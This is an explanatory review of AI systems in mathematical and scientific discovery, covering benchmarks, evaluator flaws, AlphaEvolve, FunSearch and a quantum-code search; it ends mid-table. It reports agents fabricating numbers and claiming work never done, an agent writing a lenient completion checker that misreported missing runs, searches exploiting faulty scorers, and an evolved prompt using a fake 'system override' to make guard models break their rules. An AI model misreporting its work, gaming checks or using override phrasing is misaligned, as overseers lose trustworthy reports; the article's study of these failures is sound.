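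A third round in October 2026 again had ten new problems, but this time wrong answers lost points. First Proof (2026), the organisation that runs the tests, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, made major errors in every solution. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten problems, including the three it got wrong, so the penalty does not seem to have made it hold back. Only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

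For well-posed problems of this size, the word "seldom" in premise 1 no longer describes the best models. The other half of the premise holds up better, because it still takes an expert to tell a good proof from a bad one. The organisers of the second round chose problems that several strong models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, so the results look worse than they would on typical research questions. But the contributors had already found questions that a short proof could answer, which raises the success rate. A researcher who asks for a new idea usually doesn't know whether such a proof exists. The organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

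### Problems that a program can check

HorizonMath comes closer to the kind of problem that FunSearch addresses. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes its 113 problems, of which 103 are unsolved. Some require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. Others require a construction that beats a published record, or an object that nobody has found. A program checks each answer after the model has finished, and the model does not receive the result.

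The researchers tested nine models or settings, with one scored attempt per problem. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Max" setting, solved 13 problems: seven of the ten with known solutions and six of the 103 without. Two other configurations solved some of the unsolved problems, and the remaining six solved none. One of the new results concerns an integral that arises in physics, with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

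Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

A success rate of 6 in 103 supports the claim that new and correct answers are rare. It doesn't show how many of the other 97 were confabulations, because giving up also scores zero.

The models also produced many answers that were numerically correct but used forbidden methods. The rules forbid numerical integration, for example, because a program that evaluates the original integral only restates the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex, returned 50 answers that matched numerically but broke such rules, and ten that counted as solved. A checker that compared only the digits would have credited it with 60 solutions. Wang and colleagues use another language model to detect forbidden methods, and they acknowledge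 that it sometimes misses them and sometimes flags methods that are allowed.

A proof checker rejects false proofs, but the model still has to find a correct one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, five AI models tried to settle 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about 3%, and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest, which helps explain why the rate is so much lower than in First Proof.

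Errors are less common among results that a company has chosen to publish. In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported within days that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs, together less than 5% of the release. This figure is weak evidence about unaided proposals, because it leaves out the attempts that OpenAI did not publish.

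### Research carried out by agents

In the experimental sciences, a model can invent measurements as well as arguments. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects ranged from quantum computing to materials science, and all could be done on a computer. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet, and the agents saw these conditions in advance.

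Nine AI agents then attempted each project. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, ample computing power and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its work, for up to five rounds. These agents had a lot of help, since they could run code and see the output, and they were given the research question.

None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Many papers had several of these faults.

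A paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single item. GPT-6 Astra's papers satisfied 98% of the items, but only 11 of the 15 passed. The figure of 114 therefore counts papers with at least one serious fault and does not measure how much of each paper was false. GPT-6 Astra also judged all the papers, including its own, which casts some doubt on its first-place ranking but less on the overall pattern.

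The rates differed widely between models. Kimi K3 claimed work it had not done in 12 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5 in 11, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in two. The judge came from a different company than the two Claude models, so a preference for its own answers can't explain the difference between them, which probably reflects a real improvement. Developers seem able to reduce false reports of this kind, as well as the wrong guesses on factual questions.

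The researchers read the records of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two settings but left one setting out of the program that launched the experiments. It then wrote a completion checker that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs had never started.

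Lee and colleagues describe the failing papers as "not honest", but this example looks more like an ordinary error that led to an unsupported claim. The records show that the claims were false. An accusation of deception would also require evidence that something in the model represented the truth, which the records don't usually provide.

Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents work for six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* gave a group of agents four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by a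 conference for AI-written research.

Pfister (2026) describes a much more successful system in *ScientistTwo*. Its papers are said to be of publishable, expert quality and to receive higher average ratings from AI reviewers than papers by people do. But a reviewer who reads only the finished paper can't see that an experiment never took place, whereas the judge in *Into the Unknown* compared each paper with its code and logs. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and others, who found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents.

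Agents do better when they check one another's work by running the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let agents publish and review studies on a shared server for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

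### Research ideas in prose

An untested proposal has no code or logs to inspect, so reviewers can judge only how promising it sounds. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write their own ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Here too, software assisted the model by retrieving related papers and ranking many drafts.

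In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers to carry out both the model's ideas and the human ones, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project. Scores for the model's ideas then fell further than scores for the human ideas. According to Lee and colleagues, the apparent novelty of the model's ideas largely disappeared. An idea can fail this way without containing a false statement, because a plan that sounds sensible may not work.

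Ideas can also seem new because the reviewer doesn't know the source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and told them to look for earlier work that the documents resembled. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one without acknowledgement. Reviewers who only rate novelty have less reason to search thoroughly, which may partly explain the high ratings in the 2024 study.

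Work that is correct and new can still be unimportant. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* quotes the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who helped review papers for a conference on AI-led research. She found the papers technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", and doubted that current agents could design good scientific questions. Better checking of the results would not have helped these papers, because the weakness was in what the agents chose to study.

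## What an automatic evaluator can and cannot filter

In many of the tests described so far, experts or other language models had to find the errors. The proposed remedy uses a program instead. This works only if such a program exists and takes little compute to run (premise 2), and if it removes the false candidates (premise 3). The cap set problem meets both conditions about as well as any problem can, so it is a good standard for judging other problems.

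### An exact check

In a cap set, no three distinct vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The earlier example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), contains only four triples, so a reader can check it by hand:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0), so the collection qualifies.

A program can check larger collections without going through every triple. For any two vectors a and b, the only third vector that brings the sum to zero is −(a + b) modulo 3, so the program can compute that vector for each pair and look it up in the collection. For 500 vectors, this takes 124,750 look-ups instead of 20.7 million sums.

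The check is exact only if the code implements the definition correctly. If a programmer forgets the reduction modulo 3, the evaluator would accept all 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions as a cap set, because three distinct vectors with entries of 0, 1 and 2 can never add up to zero in ordinary arithmetic. Another programmer might remember the modulus but measure the size of a cap set by the length of the list. A candidate could then return (0,0) a million times and score one million, since the list contains no three distinct vectors. Both errors are easy to fix once someone notices them.

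### The arithmetic of filtering

How much a filter helps depends on how rare the good candidates are. Suppose a model produces 100,000 candidates, of which 100 are good and 99,900 are bad. The table compares three filters.

| Filter | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Good share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer that passes 90% of good and 5% of bad candidates | 90 | 4,995 | about 2% |
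| Check that passes all good and 0.1% of bad candidates | 100 | about 100 | about 50% |
| Exact check | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The reviewer is nearly useless here because bad candidates outnumber good ones by 999 to 1. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would look competent, because about 95% of what it passed would be good. Aletheia's verifier had similar trouble with the Erdős problems, where more than two thirds of the answers it passed were wrong.

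Let g be the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good ones that pass, and f the share of bad ones that pass, which is the rate of false acceptance. Then:

good share of survivors = g·t / (g·t + (1 − g)·f)

When good candidates are rare, this share is high only if f is much smaller than g. If one candidate in a million is good, the check with a false acceptance rate of 0.1% accepts about a thousand bad candidates for every good one. An evaluator that works well enough for an easy problem can therefore fail on a hard one, even with the same error rate.

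Random false rejections do less damage. The reviewer loses 10 of the 100 good candidates, and the model can make up for this by producing about 11% more candidates. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rates but unrelated errors would leave 81 good candidates and about 250 bad ones, which raises the good share to about 24%. Using the same reviewer twice would help much less, since a fluent false proof that passes once will probably pass again.

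The calculation so far assumes a fixed false acceptance rate, which is reasonable for candidates drawn at random. But a search keeps whatever scores well. Suppose the best real solution to a problem scores 12, and a flaw in the evaluator gives one in 1,000 bad candidates a score of 60. Among 10,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one scores 60 is above 99.99%, so the top-scoring candidate is almost certainly bad, even though the evaluator scores 99.9% of bad candidates correctly.

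Independent sampling has this problem too, because it also keeps the highest-scoring candidate. In evolutionary search, the bad candidate also becomes a parent. The model writes variants of it, and many of them benefit from the same flaw, so the rate of false acceptance rises from round to round.

### What a pass establishes

Few problems allow a check as clean as the one for cap sets. Evaluators differ in what someone may conclude when a candidate passes:

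| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The object has the tested property | Whether a better object exists |
| Numerical approximation | The object has the property to within a small error | Whether an exact solution exists nearby |
| Test set | The program does well on the tested cases | How it does on other cases |
| Simulator | The design works under the simulated conditions | How it works in reality |

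*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which a team including Terence Tao applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, has examples of most of these. One is the kissing number problem, which is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. A computer stores coordinates with limited precision, so the evaluator measured how much the spheres still overlapped. Once the total fell below roughly 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one, so the approximate check was enough.

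The same study searched for spherical designs. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The evaluator accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸, and some of the accepted sets were smaller than any published design of the same degree. But the researchers did not prove that exact designs exist near these points, and they call the results high-precision candidates.

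A failed search is even weaker evidence than an approximate pass. Seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, and AlphaEvolve found such an arrangement with an error of about 10⁻²³. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003. The researchers take this as a hint that seven is the maximum, but it isn't proof, because an evaluator can score only the candidates it receives.

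Researchers can often make a check more reliable by giving up something else, such as speed or generality. For one problem in Fourier analysis, the team had a fast evaluator with ordinary rounding errors and a slower one that calculated with exact fractions. For another problem, the evaluator had to decide whether a point lies exactly on a line, which rounding makes impossible in general. The team made this check exact by restricting the search to points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, but this excluded some arrangements that no such grid can reproduce.

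In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the task is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The researchers estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best solid at 1.84, but a rigorous calculation guarantees only that it is at least 1.81. Even the lower figure is above their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. Standard geometry software was unsuitable, partly because its errors built up over thousands of steps.

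A different weakness of test sets is that they may cover only part of the task, even when every score is correct. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a program that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently on other grid sizes.

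Even a large test case can be misleading when a mathematical question concerns what happens as numbers grow without limit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for sets of N numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products, modulo a prime p. With p around a billion, it found sets that did slightly better than the known rate of N^1.5. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the sets' relatively small size and would become negligible for very large N.

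A simulator may also give high scores to ideas that fail in the real world, because the simulation may not match it closely enough. Lehman and colleagues evolved walking robots that had to move well under simulated physics, so a high score did not show that anyone could build a robot that walks equally well.

### How searches exploit evaluators

The AlphaEvolve team reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. Selection is enough to explain this behavior without assuming intent.

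The evaluator for the project's first problem had such a flaw. The researchers wanted a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays as large as possible, so the evaluator had to compute integrals. A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points. The model could propose any function, and the search always ended up with a highly irregular one whose integrals the computer estimated badly, which gave it an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. This restriction had worked on similar problems, but they didn't test it on this one.

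A more instructive case is the problem of finding the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network can contain, given its share of all possible links. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each plotted as a point by its share of links and its share of triangles. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

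The straight lines were the flaw, because parts of the true curve bulge upwards and a line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. The search placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the theoretical minimum.

The researchers repaired the evaluator by replacing the lines with a boundary that follows from a proven inequality. It runs horizontally to the left of each point and rises with a slope of 3 to the right. This boundary never falls below the true curve, so no choice of points can beat the minimum. With the new score, the search converged on the correct solution. The team noticed the original mistake because the best possible area was already known, but on an open problem, the faulty score might have looked like a new record.

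The team prevented some exploits in advance. For the touching cylinders, the evaluator checked that all contacts lay within a cube of side length 100, since solutions could otherwise exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, it divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that moving corners very close together would not improve the score.

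An unexpected result can come from a mistake in the researchers' assumptions rather than a fault in the evaluator. In one problem about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm it by ruling out all other pairs. It ruled out fewer than they expected because they had overlooked the effect of requiring each polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They then proposed two new inequalities based on the numerical results, and another mathematician later proved both. An automatic rule that rejected every surprising score would have hidden the researchers' error.

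Evaluators also have to balance strictness against the partial credit that guides a search. For the cylinders, the team could have counted how many pairs touched, but a score based on the distances between them led to faster and more successful searches. With partial credit, however, breaking a rule might raise an invalid candidate's score more than the penalty lowers it. When the researchers packed shapes into a container, they chose the penalty for overlaps so that no locally best arrangement could contain any.

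Language models are especially weak parts of an evaluator. In an experiment that the team calls somewhat artificial, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Certain wordings led the model to repeat the formula, and the best programs became those that obtained it fastest. The researchers then restricted the replies to "yes" and "no". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but it often answered incorrectly, which made the score noisy.

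A second experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models, and a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards could not reliably answer its convoluted questions. The evaluator consistently undervalued a correct solution, so producing more candidates of the same kind would not have helped. The search moved on to other wordings. The version that finally earned the full $110 bypassed the puzzle's rules by telling the guards that a system override had suspended their roles and that they must answer truthfully.

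### A quantum-code search with inflated scores

In these cases, the researchers noticed the problem fairly early. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project at IBM in which a faulty score affected three of five runs. Language models rewrote Python programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. The system screened roughly 200,000 candidate codes over about 140 hours, and using the models cost about $400.

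Such a code uses n physical qubits to store k logical qubits, which hold the information. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits for which errors on them can change that information undetected. A common figure of merit is k·d²/n, where higher is better. For the well-known "gross code", n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12, so the figure is 12.

A computer can calculate k exactly and quickly, but finding the distance d is hard in general. In the first three runs, the evaluator estimated d with a decoding method that searches at random for small undetectable errors. The size of the smallest error it finds is an upper limit on d. If the search misses a smaller one, the estimate is too high, which makes the candidate look better than it is.

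The distance estimates were up to 12 times too high, and the worst errors occurred in codes with a large k for their size. For one code with n = 360 and k = 40, the estimate was 24, while the true distance is 2. Because the formula squares the distance, this error raises the figure of merit from 0.44 to 64, more than five times that of the gross code. The evaluator had a safeguard against implausible distances, but the safeguard fully accepted any estimate up to 1.3 times the square root of n. The estimate of 24 was 1.26 times the square root, so it passed.

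As expected from the filtering arithmetic, the search at first converged on a family of codes built from two identical polynomials. Cruz-Benito and his co-authors later proved that every code of this kind has a distance of exactly 2, so it cannot correct errors. Of the 154 constructions that the first three runs produced, 87 belonged to another family whose distances are only 2 or 4. Many of these were the same code in a different form, so the 87 constructions amounted to only 12 distinct codes. In the researchers' view, the third run had in effect been maximising k alone.

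For the last two runs, the team added an exact method based on integer programming, which can prove that no smaller undetectable error exists. It found the errors in the identical-polynomial codes in less than a second. For other codes it took about ten minutes, so the team applied it only to the best candidates. The fourth run found 45 new codes, including one with n = 288, k = 50 and a proven distance of 8, for which the old method had given a distance of 34. It isn't clear how much the better evaluator contributed, because the team also changed the types of code the search could produce and the rule for keeping the candidates diverse.

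Even the repaired evaluator could not determine the exact distance of every code. In the fifth run, which explored a more complicated type of code, some calculations ran out of time and gave only upper limits. When the team rechecked 149 of these codes with more time, it lowered the reported distance of 33, in one case from 24 to 16. The final catalogue therefore separates proven distances from upper limits.

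An exact distance can also be misleading. One code with n = 288, k = 24 and a proven distance of 12 seemed to store twice as much information as the gross code with the same protection. A further test, which the evaluator did not include, showed that the code is just two separate gross codes, so it offers nothing new. None of the new codes that cannot be split into separate codes has a higher figure of merit than the best earlier code of its length.

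The team also compared the language models with a plain genetic algorithm, which changes programs by fixed rules. They scored each method only on k, because its value is exact, and added up the highest k found for each of eight grid sizes. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the language models' programs reached 704 after 213,000. But all the genetic algorithm's codes had a distance of at most 2. The score was exact but omitted distance, which also affects whether a code is useful, and the more efficient search exploited that omission more.

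The programs from the language models did generate codes with distances of 6 and more. Better edits may explain this, but the comparison can't establish it, because the genetic algorithm received no information about distance and had a much smaller budget. Some of the credit also belongs to the people who wrote the starting program for the first three runs. That program was about 300 lines long and already contained the pattern behind the higher-distance codes from those runs.

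Finally, the team tested several codes in simulations, where results can depend heavily on the simulated conditions. One new code has the same n, k and d as the gross code. In a simulation with only one type of error, at a rate of 8% per qubit, the new code lost information in 16.6% of trials and the gross code in 28.8%. With all three types of error, both failed in about 9% of trials. The team adds that a different decoding method could change this comparison, and that they have not yet simulated the errors that occur while a quantum computer's circuits run.

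### Explanations that the evaluator does not check

An evaluator usually tests an object, such as a set of vectors or a program. If a model also explains why the object works, a high score for the object doesn't show that the explanation is true. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model can get a sum right and then describe a method it did not use.

The limits of an automatic evaluator matter most when a result is supposed to hold in general. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Each coordinate of the space has p possible values, where p is prime. The evaluator measured the sets for a range of primes, but examples can't prove a formula for all primes, so the researchers asked Gemini Deep Think for a formula and a proof. In three dimensions, they could compare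 the formula with the measured sizes, and in one instance a proof checker confirmed the whole argument. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare, and the proof was too difficult for the system that translates proofs into formal language, so they had to check it by hand.

Models also comment on how good their candidates are. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tests whether such comments are accurate during an evolutionary search in the word game Contexto. Players try to guess a hidden word, and the game ranks every valid guess by its similarity in meaning to that word, which has rank 1. The models proposed words, stated the probability that each would rank in the top 100, and gave a reason. The paper compares nearly 12,000 of these reports with the words' exact ranks.

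All three models in the evolutionary search were far too confident:

| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 word | Actual share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

Higher reported confidence still tended to go with better ranks. This link was strongest for Gemma, although its stated probabilities were the furthest from the actual results. Confidence can't replace testing, but it might help a search decide which candidates to test first when each test takes a lot of time or compute.

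The model's reasons for its candidates had no measurable effect on later proposals. Each prompt for a variation on an earlier candidate included the reason the model had given for it. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps with the original reason, an unrelated one, meaningless filler or no reason. The original reason did not lead to better words, and the results rule out an average benefit of more than about 250 ranks. A benefit of that size would be small in a list of tens of thousands of words, but it could matter to a search already close to the answer.

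Selection did not make the reports more accurate either. Candidates with accurate reports were no more likely to survive, and accurate parents did not tend to have accurate offspring. Selection did improve the guesses: for one hidden word, normal selection solved the game in all five runs and random selection in only one. But the score depended only on the rank, so it did not reward accurate reports.

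The evidence comes from one word game and from models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models wrote each reason after choosing their words, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning first would help. Including the reports' accuracy in the score might improve them, but Pan and colleagues warn that the search would then optimise the reports too, so they would no longer be independent evidence. The researchers suggest instead grading the reports on proposals that play no part in selection, but have not tested this.

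## How evolutionary search builds on the candidates that pass

Because an evaluator can reject bad candidates but can't produce better ones, progress in an evolutionary search depends on what the software does with the candidates that pass: which ones it keeps, which it shows to the model again and what else it puts in the prompt. FunSearch's developers published its settings and pseudocode, so readers can follow this process in detail.

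### One cycle of FunSearch

A person first writes a specification. For the cap set problem, this is a short Python file with an evaluator, a skeleton and a starting version of the priority function, which is the only part the model rewrites. The skeleton uses this function to give every vector a priority. It then goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that does not form a forbidden triple with two vectors already in the set. The starting version of the function returns 0 for every vector.

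The skeleton prevents many false candidates because it never adds a vector that would break the rule. Any priority function that runs properly therefore produces a valid cap set, and a poor function only produces a small one. The skeleton also gives the search a head start. If the program lists the vectors in numerical order and all priorities are equal, it works backwards through the list and accepts exactly the vectors that contain no 0. In eight dimensions, that gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 vectors before the model has written anything.

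Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The software picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores.
2. It sorts them by score and names the weaker one "priority_v0" and the stronger one "priority_v1". It puts both into the prompt, followed by the first line of an unwritten function, "priority_v2".
3. The model completes the unwritten function. It does this four times for each prompt.
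4. An evaluator runs each new program on the test inputs, such as several dimensions of the cap set problem. It drops programs that crash, return an invalid result, or need more than 30 seconds or 2 GB of memory.
5. The software stores the remaining programs with their scores, so that later prompts can include them.

The prompt omits the scores. The programs' names and order suggest that each version improves on the one before, and the model continues the series. Showing two programs worked better than showing one, probably because the model can combine features of both, but adding more helped little.

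Many cycles run at once. In a typical experiment, 15 copies of the model write programs while about 150 processors evaluate them, and neither group waits for the other.

### Keeping the search varied

A search that always returned to its best program could get stuck if no small change improved that program, even if a very different one would score higher. FunSearch reduces this risk by keeping ten separate populations of programs, called islands, each starting with a copy of the user's program. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new programs go back to it.

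Every four hours, the software ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the five lowest-ranked islands. It restarts each of these with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This ends unpromising lines of development and gives the others more time.

Within an island, the software puts programs in the same cluster if they have exactly the same score on every test input. Two programs that produce cap sets of 20, 45 and 112 vectors in four, five and six dimensions belong to the same cluster, even if their code is different. The software first picks a cluster and then a program within it, so a thousand near-copies of one program do not crowd out the rest.

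The probability of picking cluster i is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

- s_i is the cluster's score, for example its average over the test inputs.
- T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the rule favours high scores.
- The sum runs over all clusters on the island.

Suppose an island has two clusters, with scores of 10 and 12. At T = 1, the probability of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. At T = 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

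FunSearch lowers the temperature as an island fills up:

T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs stored on the island, and "n mod N" is the remainder after dividing n by N. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set T₀ to 0.1 and N to 30,000. The search therefore samples weaker clusters more often when an island is new, then increasingly favors the best ones as programs accumulate. When the island reaches 30,000 programs, the temperature returns to 0.1 and starts to fall again.

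The researchers do not explain the restart. It probably makes weaker clusters more likely to be chosen again after a long period of concentrating on the strongest. It also keeps T from reaching zero at 30,000 programs, where the formula would stop working. One experiment ran at a pace of two million programs in two days. At that pace, each island receives an average of about 17,000 new programs between resets, so an island would typically have to survive at least one reset to reach the restart.

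Selection strongly favors the highest-scoring cluster, even at the starting temperature of T = 0.1. A cluster that trails the leader by two points has about a two-in-a-billion chance of being chosen over it, while one that trails by 0.1 points has a 27% chance. Lower-scoring clusters are therefore chosen mainly when their scores are close to the leader's, and much of the variety probably comes from the islands.

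Within a cluster, the software favours shorter programs. The shortest is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest.

### What FunSearch found

FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets in three to seven dimensions. In eight dimensions, it found one with 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding a set that large.

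Getting a program as well as a list of vectors helped the researchers understand the set. They noticed that the first 128 vectors contained no zeros. The code also compared entries at mirrored positions, and this gave them a clue to which vectors the set included. They eventually described the whole set by hand as four groups of 128 vectors, each with its own rule.

The team also studied how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If cₙ is its size in n dimensions, the capacity C is the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The set of 512 in eight dimensions gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the known bound of 2.2180. To improve on 2.2180, the team searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

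| Source of the bound | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result (2022) | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 12 dimensions | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 15 dimensions | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 24 dimensions | 2.2202 |

The researchers introduced the restriction to symmetric sets themselves. They studied the program behind the first improvement and saw that it treated the coordinates in groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then rewrote the skeleton so that FunSearch would consider only sets with this symmetry. This made the search space much smaller and made higher dimensions feasible. About four fifths of the total gain came after this step. The best known upper bound on C is 2.756, so the true value remains very uncertain.

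For online bin packing, FunSearch started from "best fit", a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. Item sizes in the Weibull instances follow a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems.

| Test instances | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
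| OR-Library, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR-Library, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Several of the evolved rules put an item in the fullest bin only if it fits tightly, and otherwise choose a bin with more space left. In the OR-Library instances, no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 in a bin is wasted. Best fit often leaves such gaps, and the evolved rules tend to avoid them.

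These results were easier to reproduce than the cap set record. All ten runs on the Weibull instances produced a better rule than best fit, and all 15 runs on admissible sets improved the earlier bound on C. The bin-packing rules also worked on instances much larger than those used in the search. But the item sizes in the test instances followed the same distribution as in training, so the table doesn't show how the rules would perform on other distributions.

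The search for the admissible set in 15 dimensions required about two million programs. The researchers estimate that repeating such an experiment on rented hardware with a freely available model would cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. Failed runs add to the cost of a discovery. If each of the 140 cap set runs cost about as much, the record in eight dimensions cost between $112,000 and $196,000.

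### The developers' explanation

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context and is mainly a source of varied programs that run, so it does not need to understand cap sets. Most of its useful suggestions improve only slightly on the programs in the prompt, and the search accumulates these improvements. The team chose a fast model over a better but slower one, which fits this view, but the explanation is an interpretation that they did not measure directly.

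"Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models" also attributes its results to searching for programs instead of solutions. The admissible set in 24 dimensions contains 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. If the best solutions have a regular structure, short programs can describe them, and a search that favours short programs is more likely to find them. Language models may help here because they learned from code written by people, which also tends to follow regular patterns.

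This account helps explain the researchers' three conditions for a suitable problem: a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton. If most changes are small and unsuccessful, the search must test many of them, and a skeleton keeps the model from wasting attempts on code that already works. MAX-SAT is one suitable problem. The goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, and the number satisfied can serve as the score.

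### Evolving descriptions along with code

Evolution of Heuristics needs far fewer calls to the model. It stores each heuristic as code along with a description of the idea in a few sentences, which Liu and colleagues call a "thought". The model writes the thought first, then the code that implements it.

FunSearch always prompts the model for the next version of a function, but Evolution of Heuristics uses five different prompts. Two of them include several earlier heuristics. In one, the model has to write a heuristic as different from these as possible, and in the other it has to identify their common idea and build a new heuristic on it. The remaining three prompts include a single heuristic, and the model has to improve it, change its parameters or remove redundant parts.

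In the bin-packing experiment, each generation used every prompt 20 times, producing up to 100 new heuristics. The software then kept the best 20 of the old and new ones. Twenty generations took about 2,000 calls to the model, while FunSearch used around a million.

The choice of parents is also much less strict. A heuristic of rank r in a population of N becomes a parent with probability proportional to 1/(r + N). In a population of 20, the best heuristic is only 1.9 times as likely to become a parent as the worst. Most of the selection happens when the software discards all but the best 20.

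Liu and colleagues compared their best rule with one the FunSearch team had published. The table again shows the excess over the theoretical minimum.

| Items | Bin capacity | Best fit | FunSearch | Evolution of Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
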